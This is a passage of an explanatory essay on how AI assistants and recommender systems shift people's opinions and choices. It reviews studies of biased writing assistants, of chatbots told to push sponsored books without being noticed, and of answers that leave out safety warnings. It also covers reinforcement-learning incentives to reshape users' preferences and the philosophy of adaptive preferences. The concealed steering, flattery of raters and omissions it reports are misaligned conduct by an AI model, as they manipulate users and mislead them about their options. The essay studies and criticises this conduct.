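According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after, but neither approach reduced the shift.

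These experiments measured attitudes, but the warnings bring them a little closer to measuring endorsement. A participant who was told that her assistant was biased, and still gave the shifted opinion, knew a relevant fact that unwarned participants didn't. She may have considered the arguments and found them good, or the warning may have given her no way to correct her opinion. To correct it, she would have had to estimate how far the assistant had moved her, and most participants thought it hadn't moved them at all. She also hadn't seen the other side's arguments. Researchers could get closer to her endorsed view by showing her those arguments and asking again a few weeks later.

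Neither study tracked attitudes beyond the writing session, so we don't know how long the shift lasts or whether it builds up with daily use. The researchers also made their assistants strongly one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended position. Ordinary autocomplete is presumably less consistently one-sided, so its effect on any one opinion may be smaller.

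### A shopping assistant with a favourite

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 British participants talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, then said which one they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to favour one book, subtly and without lying, and varied which book it favoured.

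One participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant conceded that this pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, but recommended the realistic *Norwegian Wood* as a chance to try something new. It could have used the same stated preference to justify either book, because it could recommend a book for matching the participant's taste or for differing from it.

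Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have changed their choice if the assistant had favoured the other book. Each person used only one version of the assistant, so this figure comes from comparing the two groups. No group used a neutral assistant, so we can't tell what people would have picked without any steering. Participants also rated the favoured book 19% more attractive.

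When asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 39% had not noticed that it had. This share is high given that the instructions had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. That disclosure also means the steering was only partly covert. Those who noticed the steering still tended to choose the favoured book. The purchase was hypothetical, and the study measured picks and ratings immediately after the conversation but did not check later whether people wanted the book they had picked.

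### Sponsored books chosen at random

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made the choice more realistic. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive it. The computer randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five recent language models:

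- In the placement group, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally.
- In the persuasion group, the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people to take sponsored books.
- In the labelled group, the assistant did the same, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- In the concealed group, the assistant had to persuade people without letting them notice.

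The table shows how many participants picked a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
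| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to an assistant made little difference unless the researchers had told it to persuade. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, far fewer than in Werner's experiment, perhaps because nobody had told them the assistant served a seller.

The assistants praised the sponsored books and added caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat words. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end with a sponsored pick. The use of each technique was left to the models, so the techniques may not have caused the picks. If they did, the assistants influenced people's choices partly by making the other books look worse than they were.

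Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. Their reported standard errors are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. They also tested the labelled group about two weeks after the group without labels. It is safer to conclude that a large effect remained with labels than that labels did nothing.

### Did people stand by the sponsored book?

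The experiment is unusually informative about the selection gap because the computer chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they suited participants no better than the other books in the results. The persuasion group picked sponsored books 34 percentage points more often than the placement group, so for at least 34 people in every 100, what the assistant wrote determined whether they took a sponsored book. In a set of five results, the sponsored book would be a participant's best match only about one time in five. Many of these people therefore probably passed over a book they would have rated higher on reflection, though perhaps only slightly higher.

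Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people valued their picks. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be due to chance, by 3.2 points in the placement group, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups.

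Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistants had produced "genuine conviction". The second decision is close to a test of endorsement, since people made it knowing how the assistant had influenced them. Most of those who had kept the book kept it again, but the share fell by 5 points from 30–39%, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up.

Participants also chose between the book and $1, whereas a test of the selection gap would have had them choose between that book and the others. A reader who would rate the sponsored book at 7 and a neglected one at 9 might sensibly keep the sponsored book if the only alternative is $1. Letting participants return to the catalogue after the explanation would show whether they still wanted the same book.

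It is also hard to tell why people gave up their books. The share who kept their book fell in the placement group, although that assistant had barely changed what people picked. Some participants may have resented the attempt to influence them without thinking any less of the book. Few participants can have cared much about these books, since almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when the researchers offered $2. The experiment took about 11 minutes, and nobody checked later whether people read what they chose or were glad that they had.

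### Spending more on a T-shirt

In ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe a smaller experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on a piece of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products.

People who used an assistant spent more than those who searched on their own. With the steering version, the difference averaged over €1 on a budget of €15. The four groups chose products with similar customer ratings on Amazon. People who used an assistant reported less trust and found the task harder.

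Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised spending without improving quality. They attribute this to the assistants favouring established brands, which tend to cost more, while Amazon's search favours bestsellers. The experiment measured picks and prices with real money, an advantage over Werner's hypothetical purchase. But average ratings from other customers are a poor substitute for the buyer's own view. A buyer might endorse paying an extra euro for a brand she likes, or regret it a week later. Zac and Gal don't report what buyers thought after the purchase.

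### What assistants offer when nobody tells them to steer

Two of the assistants in that experiment were ordinary products with no instructions to raise prices. An assistant can favour some options without anyone intending it, for instance because those options appear more often in its training text.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChoiceEval, an audit developed to look for such patterns. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 2,070 questions on ten topics, from running shoes to universities, and checked them by hand. Each topic had 23 questions for each of nine kinds of user, such as people who are on a budget or care about the environment. In March 2025, the researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

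The models named the same favourites whoever seemed to be asking. Tesla made the top five in about 90% of answers about electric cars for all three models. To measure national favouritism, Rienecker and colleagues counted how often American and European options appeared and calculated

log ratio = log[(American count + 0.5) / (European count + 0.5)]

where the 0.5 prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means equal numbers. The table converts their average results for four topics into ordinary ratios, so 4.4 means that American options appeared 4.4 times as often as European ones.

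| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 143 | 80 | 56 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Weekend city breaks | 5.5 | 47 | 0.4 |

A high ratio can occur without favouritism. Europe has few well-known laptop makers, so even a fair assistant would recommend mostly American and Asian laptops. The researchers therefore compared some topics with outside rankings. The top ten universities in one world ranking included five European and four American ones, and the ten bestselling running shoe brands included three European and four American ones. The models' recommendations were much more American than either ranking.

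The result for city breaks is less convincing. Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' suggestions with the cities that attract the most international visitors. Most of those are in Asia, but few people cross an ocean for a weekend. All the questions were in English and didn't give the user's location, so the models may have answered as if the user were American. A list of cities close to home may be just what an American wants, but a Swede who asked the same question would get poor options, and her omission gap could be large even if she chose sensibly among them.

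The audit measured what the models offered and involved no users, so it has no data on what people chose, thought or endorsed. The models are old, and newer ones may tend to offer different options. Repeating the questions five times gave very similar answers, but this shows only that the models' suggestions were stable that month.

### Agents that choose for people

An assistant can also choose for the user instead of offering options. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) examined how people's recorded tastes change when an AI agent, meaning an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, makes the choices. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, they formed 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed, and GPT-4o chose one page from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age, gender, ten other followed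 pages and a summary of their status updates.

The researchers compared these choices with a random pick from each pair. Both agents favoured popular pages, which made users' selections less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. An agent that knows someone likes volleyball and Taylor Swift may keep picking whatever best fits that description.

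In a second study, 348 people each picked 10–15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents picked the same number for them. The generic agent's picks were again much less distinctive than people's own, by 2.2 standard deviations, while the personalised agent's were more distinctive, by 0.74. The paper's subtitle says that AI agents reduce the distinctiveness of people's choices, but this fits generic agents better than personalised ones.

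The second study also varied the catalogue's order, which was random for some people and chosen by ChatGPT for others. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's picks were. People may resist an assistant's ranking more easily when they can still see the whole catalogue, although the study may have been too small to detect modest effects.

The distinctiveness and variety of a set of picks don't show whether the user endorses it. In the Facebook study, the user already followed both pages in every pair, so she might have been content with either. But she could accept each of the 50 choices and still dislike the set as a whole, for example if the agent always picked stars like Lady Gaga over pages like her local choir's. The agents' choices also had no consequences for the users, so the research can't show whether people who live with such choices come to prefer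 them.

### Steering by asking questions

Assistants often ask questions before they recommend anything. The economist Martino Banchio, writing for Bocconi University about research with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit, argues that much of an assistant's influence on the user's choice comes from these questions. An assistant can control which options the user sees and in what order, though it can't make the final choice for her.

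An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if she answers every question truthfully. A user wants somewhere to eat, and on reflection would rate the three available restaurants as follows:

| Restaurant | Food | Atmosphere | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fish | Quiet | 9 |
| B | Meat | Lively | 6 |
| C | Fish | Lively | 4 |

She prefers meat to fish, but she cares more about being able to hear her friends. If the assistant asks "quiet or lively?", she says quiet and it recommends A. If it asks "meat or fish?", she says meat and it recommends B. Her selection gap is zero in both cases because she picks the best option she sees. But the second question leaves her with an omission gap of 3 points, and she has no obvious reason to suspect it because the recommendation matches her answer.

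If the assistant's goal is to find a user the best restaurant, it should ask about atmosphere first. If one restaurant pays for customers, it should ask about food first. But the assistant usually doesn't know the user's tastes, which limits how well it can steer her choice. Banchio compares an assistant that always follows the same script to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers will follow the advice, and others will ignore it.

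According to Banchio, the solution is for the assistant to vary the order of its questions and recommendations at random, since this guarantees a minimum level of success whatever the user's tastes. Success means achieving the assistant's goal, so randomness could help an advertiser as well as a user. It would also make steering harder to spot, because two people with the same tastes might get different questions even when no one is steering them. Banchio's argument is theoretical, and he reports no measurements in his account of what users picked, believed or endorsed.

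### When a request for short answers removes the choice

Some assistants store notes about their users and apply them to later conversations. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested the effect of a note saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Cahyono gave five language models 100 everyday questions, each with some facts about the user, and changed only the stored notes. For 20 of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, the right answer depended on the user's own priorities.

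Two other language models judged the answers. An answer counted as deciding for the user if both agreed that it picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With neutral notes, this happened in 0–3% of answers. The table shows how often it happened with the short-answer preference, and how often answers to all 100 questions left out at least one piece of critical information, such as a safety warning.

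| Model | Decided for the user, with preference | Left out critical information, neutral notes | Left out critical information, with preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 4% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 9% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 4% | 12% |

Each figure in the first column is based on only 40 answers, so 3% is one answer and 38% is 15 answers. The differences between models are large enough to suggest that the problem isn't inevitable. In one answer, Gemini told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh, saying it was easier and better for the climate, and gave no reason why someone might prefer to fly.

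The user would have trouble noticing what was left out, because every sentence in the shortened answer can be true and checking the facts won't reveal the omission. In another of Cahyono's scenarios, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. An answer that names a sheltered spot but omits the danger of carbon monoxide contains nothing false, and the user may not know to ask about the danger. With the short-answer preference stored, 78–96% of the answers that left out critical information didn't indicate that anything was missing.

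She may also have forgotten the preference, or have stated it when asking about something trivial. The assistant then treats a preference about style as a preference about how much to be told. This is a poor inference, because someone can sincerely want short answers and still want to hear about carbon monoxide. The insurance case is less clear, because some people who ask for short answers may want the assistant to choose for them, and would endorse its doing so. Cahyono's standard allows for this, since it requires only that an assistant say when it has picked an option or shortened an answer.

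Short answers can still include the important parts. With the same preference stored, Gemini gave a 23-word answer to the generator question that kept the warning about distance. Cahyono also had the models list the essential points before looking at the user's profile, then write a simple answer. He tested this with notes describing the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and with a request to keep things simple. The share of answers that decided for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to 0% for Claude Haiku and from 35% to 5% for Gemini.

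This experiment measured the models' answers without any human users, so it can't show how often people would have followed the advice or regretted it. A language model wrote the scenarios, and only Cahyono reviewed them. A follow-up could give one group the shortened answers and another the full ones, ask both to choose, and then show the first group what the short answers had left out. Anyone who then changed their choice would have found an omission they couldn't have seen from the short answer alone.

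## Why a system trained on choices may change the chooser

In the writing and shopping experiments, the assistants pushed people towards an opinion or a book because researchers had designed the assistants to do so. A system can also change its users without being designed to. If engineers train it to collect as many clicks as possible over a long period, the training favours anything that raises clicks later, including making users easier to please.

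### An incentive without an intention

In an example with invented numbers, a platform shows a user one of two items each round. She clicks on the calm item with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on the gripping item with probability 0.4 the first time, but each showing raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.8. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the platform always shows the same item.

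| Rounds | Calm item | Gripping item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Software that maximises the next click always shows the calm item, so it never measures how much she could come to like the gripping one. If it instead maximises clicks over ten rounds, it shows the gripping item from the start, which gets a tenth of a click less in the first round but two more clicks overall.

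In reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, the software tries sequences of actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high total reward. If showing the gripping item early leads to more clicks later, training makes the software more likely to show it early, whatever the reason for the extra clicks. The software can therefore change her without planning to, and without any concept of a preference.

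Software that optimizes only for the next click can have a similar effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points to the people who keep retraining and adjusting the software. Suppose a company tries a calm version and a gripping version on two groups of users for ten rounds, and keeps whichever gets more clicks. It will keep the gripping one, even though neither version optimizes for anything beyond the next click.

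The incentive depends on the numbers. If the user's interest in the gripping item levelled off at 0.5, showing it every round would earn 4.9 clicks over ten rounds, fewer than showing the calm item. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for simple cases in which a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the switch.

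Keeping systems short-sighted, which might seem safer, can encourage other kinds of influence. Short-sighted software will show clickbait because it gets an immediate click, even though it later reduces the user's trust in the platform. Software with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues note was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The extra clicks don't show whether the user endorses the change, just as the new accounts people followed on X didn't. In the two-self model of social media, a feed can even keep people on it longer without changing what they want.

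### Do deployed systems exploit this incentive?

YouTube has run tests with real viewers on individual components of its recommender that use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that these components changed watch time by less than 1%. The tests show that this kind of training has reached the public, but we can't tell from watch time whether viewers' tastes changed.

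Google has measured long-term changes in how likely people are to interact with the ads next to its search results. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call these changes "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". Their research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the changes depend on the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked on before. They used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google then halved the advertising on mobile devices, because showing fewer ads earned less at first but more over time.

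This is the same trade as in the illustration, a short-term loss for a long-term gain from a changed user. But people at Google made it deliberately, and most users would presumably endorse seeing fewer and better ads. Users' greater willingness to look at ads may also have been a reasonable response to better ads rather than a change in what they wanted.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the most relevant field experiment, which tested a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night viewing. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. Compared with the control group, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign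 ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them, it had little evidence that these users would watch them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept suggesting similar videos afterwards. In terms of the illustration, the users would have clicked on the gripping item with probability 0.8 all along, and the software only had to learn this.

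A week of celebrity videos could also have given people a taste for them, which would have led to much the same clicks and the same update to the recommender. Luo and colleagues compare users who had previously seen more or less of this content to help separate their explanation from persuasion and novelty. A more direct test would stop the recommender from learning from what a random half of the users did during the campaign. If those users kept watching more celebrity videos anyway, their tastes had probably changed. Even if people wanted these videos all along, those who watch more videos at 3 a.m. after a reminder to sleep may not endorse doing so.

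None of this evidence shows that a deployed recommender raised its clicks by making people easier to please. The platform's staff chose to boost the sleep videos, so the software didn't find that strategy on its own. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, though, because *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that it is difficult to establish that a harmful shift has occurred. One promising approach it mentions is to ask users what they would want their own preferences to be, known as their meta-preferences.

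### Predicting the shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before platforms launch a new recommender, they predict how it would change people's preferences. Since a platform can't observe preferences, the method infers them from records of which items users saw and which they chose.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences. A formula then converts that estimate into the probability that she will choose each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit real users' choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer a list to a simulated user. The network predicts her pick, adds it to her history, and estimates her preferences again. Repeating these steps many times produces a forecast of how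 her preferences would develop under a recommender that no real person has used.

They then need to decide which changes to worry about. They don't try to define a bad change, and instead name some "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as suspicious. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if the recommender picked items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a baseline is

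distance = sum over time of [value of her pick under her new preferences − value of the same pick under the baseline preferences]

If a recommender has led her to love videos she would otherwise have found dull, the distance is large. The researchers can also train a recommender to keep the distance small by rewarding it for the sum of three values: how much she likes each pick now, how much she would have liked it with her initial preferences, and how much she would have liked it after using the random feed.

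They tested the method only on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users with preferences in some regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions. The table shows the average total value of users' picks when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted recommenders maximise the immediate reward, and the long-sighted ones maximise the total reward.

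| Value of the picks according to | Short-sighted | Long-sighted | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised version's high total is unsurprising because its training rewarded that total.

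Carroll and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the platform has to rely on the network's estimates. They trained the long-sighted recommenders using only the network's simulated users. The penalised version's true score was 15.52 and the unpenalised version's was 3.36. The network ranked them correctly but estimated the unpenalised score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A platform using these estimates would have picked the right recommender but underestimated how far the other one would move people from the baselines.

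The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the system would gain by changing people's preferences, which may not be true of every real platform. They also had to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives the user's next choice, so a platform could use the method to predict a change in people's clicking habits, but not to tell whether people would endorse that change.

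The baselines also have problems. Users with the random feed drifted in the opposite direction from users of the other recommenders. A penalty based on initial preferences also discourages changes that people would welcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between having no incentive to change someone's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. The first is often better, because we don't want software to stop people from changing their minds when they hear a good argument.

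### Which self should judge?

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine what a system should aim for if it can influence the person it serves. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making system has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. They instead let the reward function change with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this and scores it at −100 each time. But seeing them once turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. If we score leaving him alone at 0, showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row has the following value:

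| Who judges all three showings? | Total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Never show them |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always show them |
| Final Bob | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Always show them |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the third row, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by persuading or flattering the rater.

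Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can lock people into preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, then under this rule it should keep showing them to him, and convert him back if he later changes his mind. Initial Bob looks like the obvious judge only because the example begins before he believes in them.

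It can also push people away from their initial preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and then he hates it. By Derek's original standards, the assistant should keep him writing anyway.

The scores don't determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should be used to judge the change. Suppose instead that Bob is a child who hates piano practice and comes to love it, with the same scores of −100 and +100. Many people would now favor his later preferences, although the mathematics is identical. Treating the two cases differently requires a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

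Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system follows one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This would protect both versions of Bob, but the only policy it permits in his case is to do nothing, and it would also forbid the piano lessons.

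This work is theoretical, so its examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The researchers assume that the system's designer knows all the reward functions and how they change. Real designers know much less, but even if they knew all this, they would still have to choose which reward function to judge by.

### Setting a limit on influence

Another approach is to accept that systems will change people and limit how much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as one of five constraints on AI systems. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If θ stands for her preferences and *d* for some measure of distance, the divergence at time *t* is

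Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected θ at time *t* with the system, expected θ at time *t* under the baseline)

A system is acceptable only if Δ(*t*) never exceeds a step limit and the sum of all divergences stays within a total budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the step limit to control how fast preferences change and the budget to control how much they change overall.

An example with invented numbers suggests that the formula doesn't quite do this. Suppose a user's interest in politics would stay at 4 out of 10 under the baseline. The step limit is 1.5, and the four-week budget is 6.

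| Her interest with the system, week by week | Divergences | Total | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 5 | No |
| 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | Yes |

The gradual change breaks the step limit in the fourth week, although her interest never rises by more than half a point in a week, while the sudden jump passes. This happens because Δ(*t*) measures her distance from the baseline, not her change since the previous week. A lasting change also keeps using up the budget each week after she has stopped changing. Because the formula compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to push someone 3 points up or down could show no divergence. Designers could fix the first problem by limiting how much Δ(*t*) can change each week, and the last by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

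Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system, since a pupil whose interests never changed would have learned little. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is not good enough when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. A strict limit would then prevent a system from helping that person recover. On social media, the X experiment suggested that a chronological feed would not be a neutral baseline either.

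Another of their five constraints requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. Bob the believer would easily pass that test. A limit on influence could rule out his conversion, but only with a suitable baseline, distance measure and budget. The proposal specifies none of these, and Kanwal and Tran have not tested it on people or in simulations.

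### Users who ration their clicks

Users can also try to protect their own tastes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person who notices that recommendations are changing her opinion and responds by ignoring some of them. Her opinion lies between −1 (against something) and 1 (in favour). After each click, her new opinion is a weighted average:

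new opinion = α × original opinion + β × latest opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

When she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out, and over time her opinion moves back towards the original one.

Suppose she starts at −1 and the platform always recommends items at 1, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at 0.25, so she goes from opponent to mild supporter. If she clicks less whenever her opinion has drifted more than 0.5 from where it began, it ends up no higher than −0.5. If she gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1.

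When she clicks less, she misses content she enjoys. In the model, her overall benefit depends on her average enjoyment minus a penalty for how far her opinion has moved, so rationing her clicks benefits her only if she cares enough about that movement. The model also assumes that she enjoys items more when they are close to her opinion. She therefore enjoys the recommendations more as her opinion drifts towards them, much as happens with the gripping item in the first illustration.

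In a second paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add friends who influence one another. The user now clicks with some probability and reduces it each time she finds she has drifted too far. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view, that probability falls towards zero. The recommender then has no direct effect on her, but it can still influence her through friends who keep clicking.

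Both papers rely on proofs and simulations, and some of their assumptions are generous to the user. One is that she knows how far her opinion has moved, but people who wrote with a biased assistant misremembered their earlier views as closer to the assistant's. Another is that her opinion returns to its starting point when she stops clicking, but on X, seven weeks without the algorithm didn't detectably reverse anyone's politics.

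The model also assumes that her original opinion is the one worth protecting. If she started out misinformed and the recommendations were accurate, limiting her clicks would preserve her mistaken opinion.

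## Whether a preference adapted to the menu is one's own

When a curator has changed someone's preferences, it is unclear how much weight the new ones deserve. Much of the philosophical debate about this goes back to Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes.

### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox sees some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that someone forms because other options are out of reach, whatever those options are like. Elster asks why a society should use people's wants to decide what they get if the likely decision has already shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his not wanting them can't justify keeping them from him.

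Curated menus can create the same circularity. If a platform stops showing someone documentaries and she loses interest in them, her lack of interest is a poor reason to keep leaving them out.

Two similar changes in preference are less troubling. A fox who tastes a grape and finds it sour has learned something, and he would still think it sour if the vine hung lower. A fox who knows the grapes are good, accepts that he can't have them, and sets out to develop a taste for blackberries is doing what Elster calls character planning. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster thinks people plan their character consciously, while adaptive preferences form "behind the back" of the person who has them.

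On Elster's account, the fox changes his mind to escape the discomfort of wanting grapes he can't reach. He can see the grapes, but people choosing from a curated menu often can't see what was left out. Someone whose assistant leaves out an option without telling her may feel no such discomfort, so if her tastes change, the more likely cause is familiarity with the options she does see.

### Coming to accept deprivation

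The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum write about a broader kind of adaptation, in which people get used to hardship over a lifetime. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, these people report higher wellbeing than their circumstances warrant. A government that relied on such reports might conclude that its poorest citizens needed little help.

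The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a physically abusive husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women simply had to put up with.

Vasanti seems to have lowered her expectations. She didn't persuade herself, as the fox did, that what she lacked was worthless. If we compared her choice only with the options she thought she had, we might find no selection gap, but the omission gap between those options and a safe life could still be very large.

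*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it isn't because they are adaptive. That seems right about much of Vasanti's case, since the abuse would be just as wrong if she had never got used to it. But adaptation still matters to anyone who relies on her choices as evidence of what she wants.

### An argument that proves too much

A critic of curated menus might argue as follows, where a choice has "authority" if it gives other people a reason to respect it:

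1. A person's choice has authority because it expresses what she endorses.
2. The curator caused her to endorse this option.
3. An endorsement that someone else caused has no authority.
4. Therefore, her choice of this option has no authority.

The third premise is the weak one. Parents decide what their children eat, and teachers decide which novels their pupils read. A woman who loves opera because a friend kept buying her tickets really does love opera. Christman (1991) writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that "no person is self-made". If outside causes deprived an endorsement of authority, her earlier indifference to opera would also lack authority, because it had outside causes too.

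The premise still fails if it is limited to people who want to influence us, because the teacher wants her pupils to enjoy the novels and the friend presumably wanted company at the opera. The critic needs a narrower premise, that certain ways of causing an endorsement deprive it of authority. Philosophers have proposed several tests for identifying those ways.

### Does she endorse the preference now?

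The simplest test is whether the person stands by her preference when she reflects on it, regardless of how she came to have it. This is similar to Frankfurt's account of wanting to want something. The opera lover easily passes this test.

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented a character called the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and considers her own interests less important than his. She is content with this arrangement. Many feminist philosophers doubt that her preference for deferring is her own, because the social pressures that produced it may also have taught her to approve of it.

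Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who was brought up to obey her husband but doesn't want to wash the dishes, and who wishes she were free of such disobedient desires. The test favours that wish because it is her view about her own desires. Friedman thinks her reluctance may be the better guide to what is really hers.

The test can also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs.

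### Would she accept how it formed?

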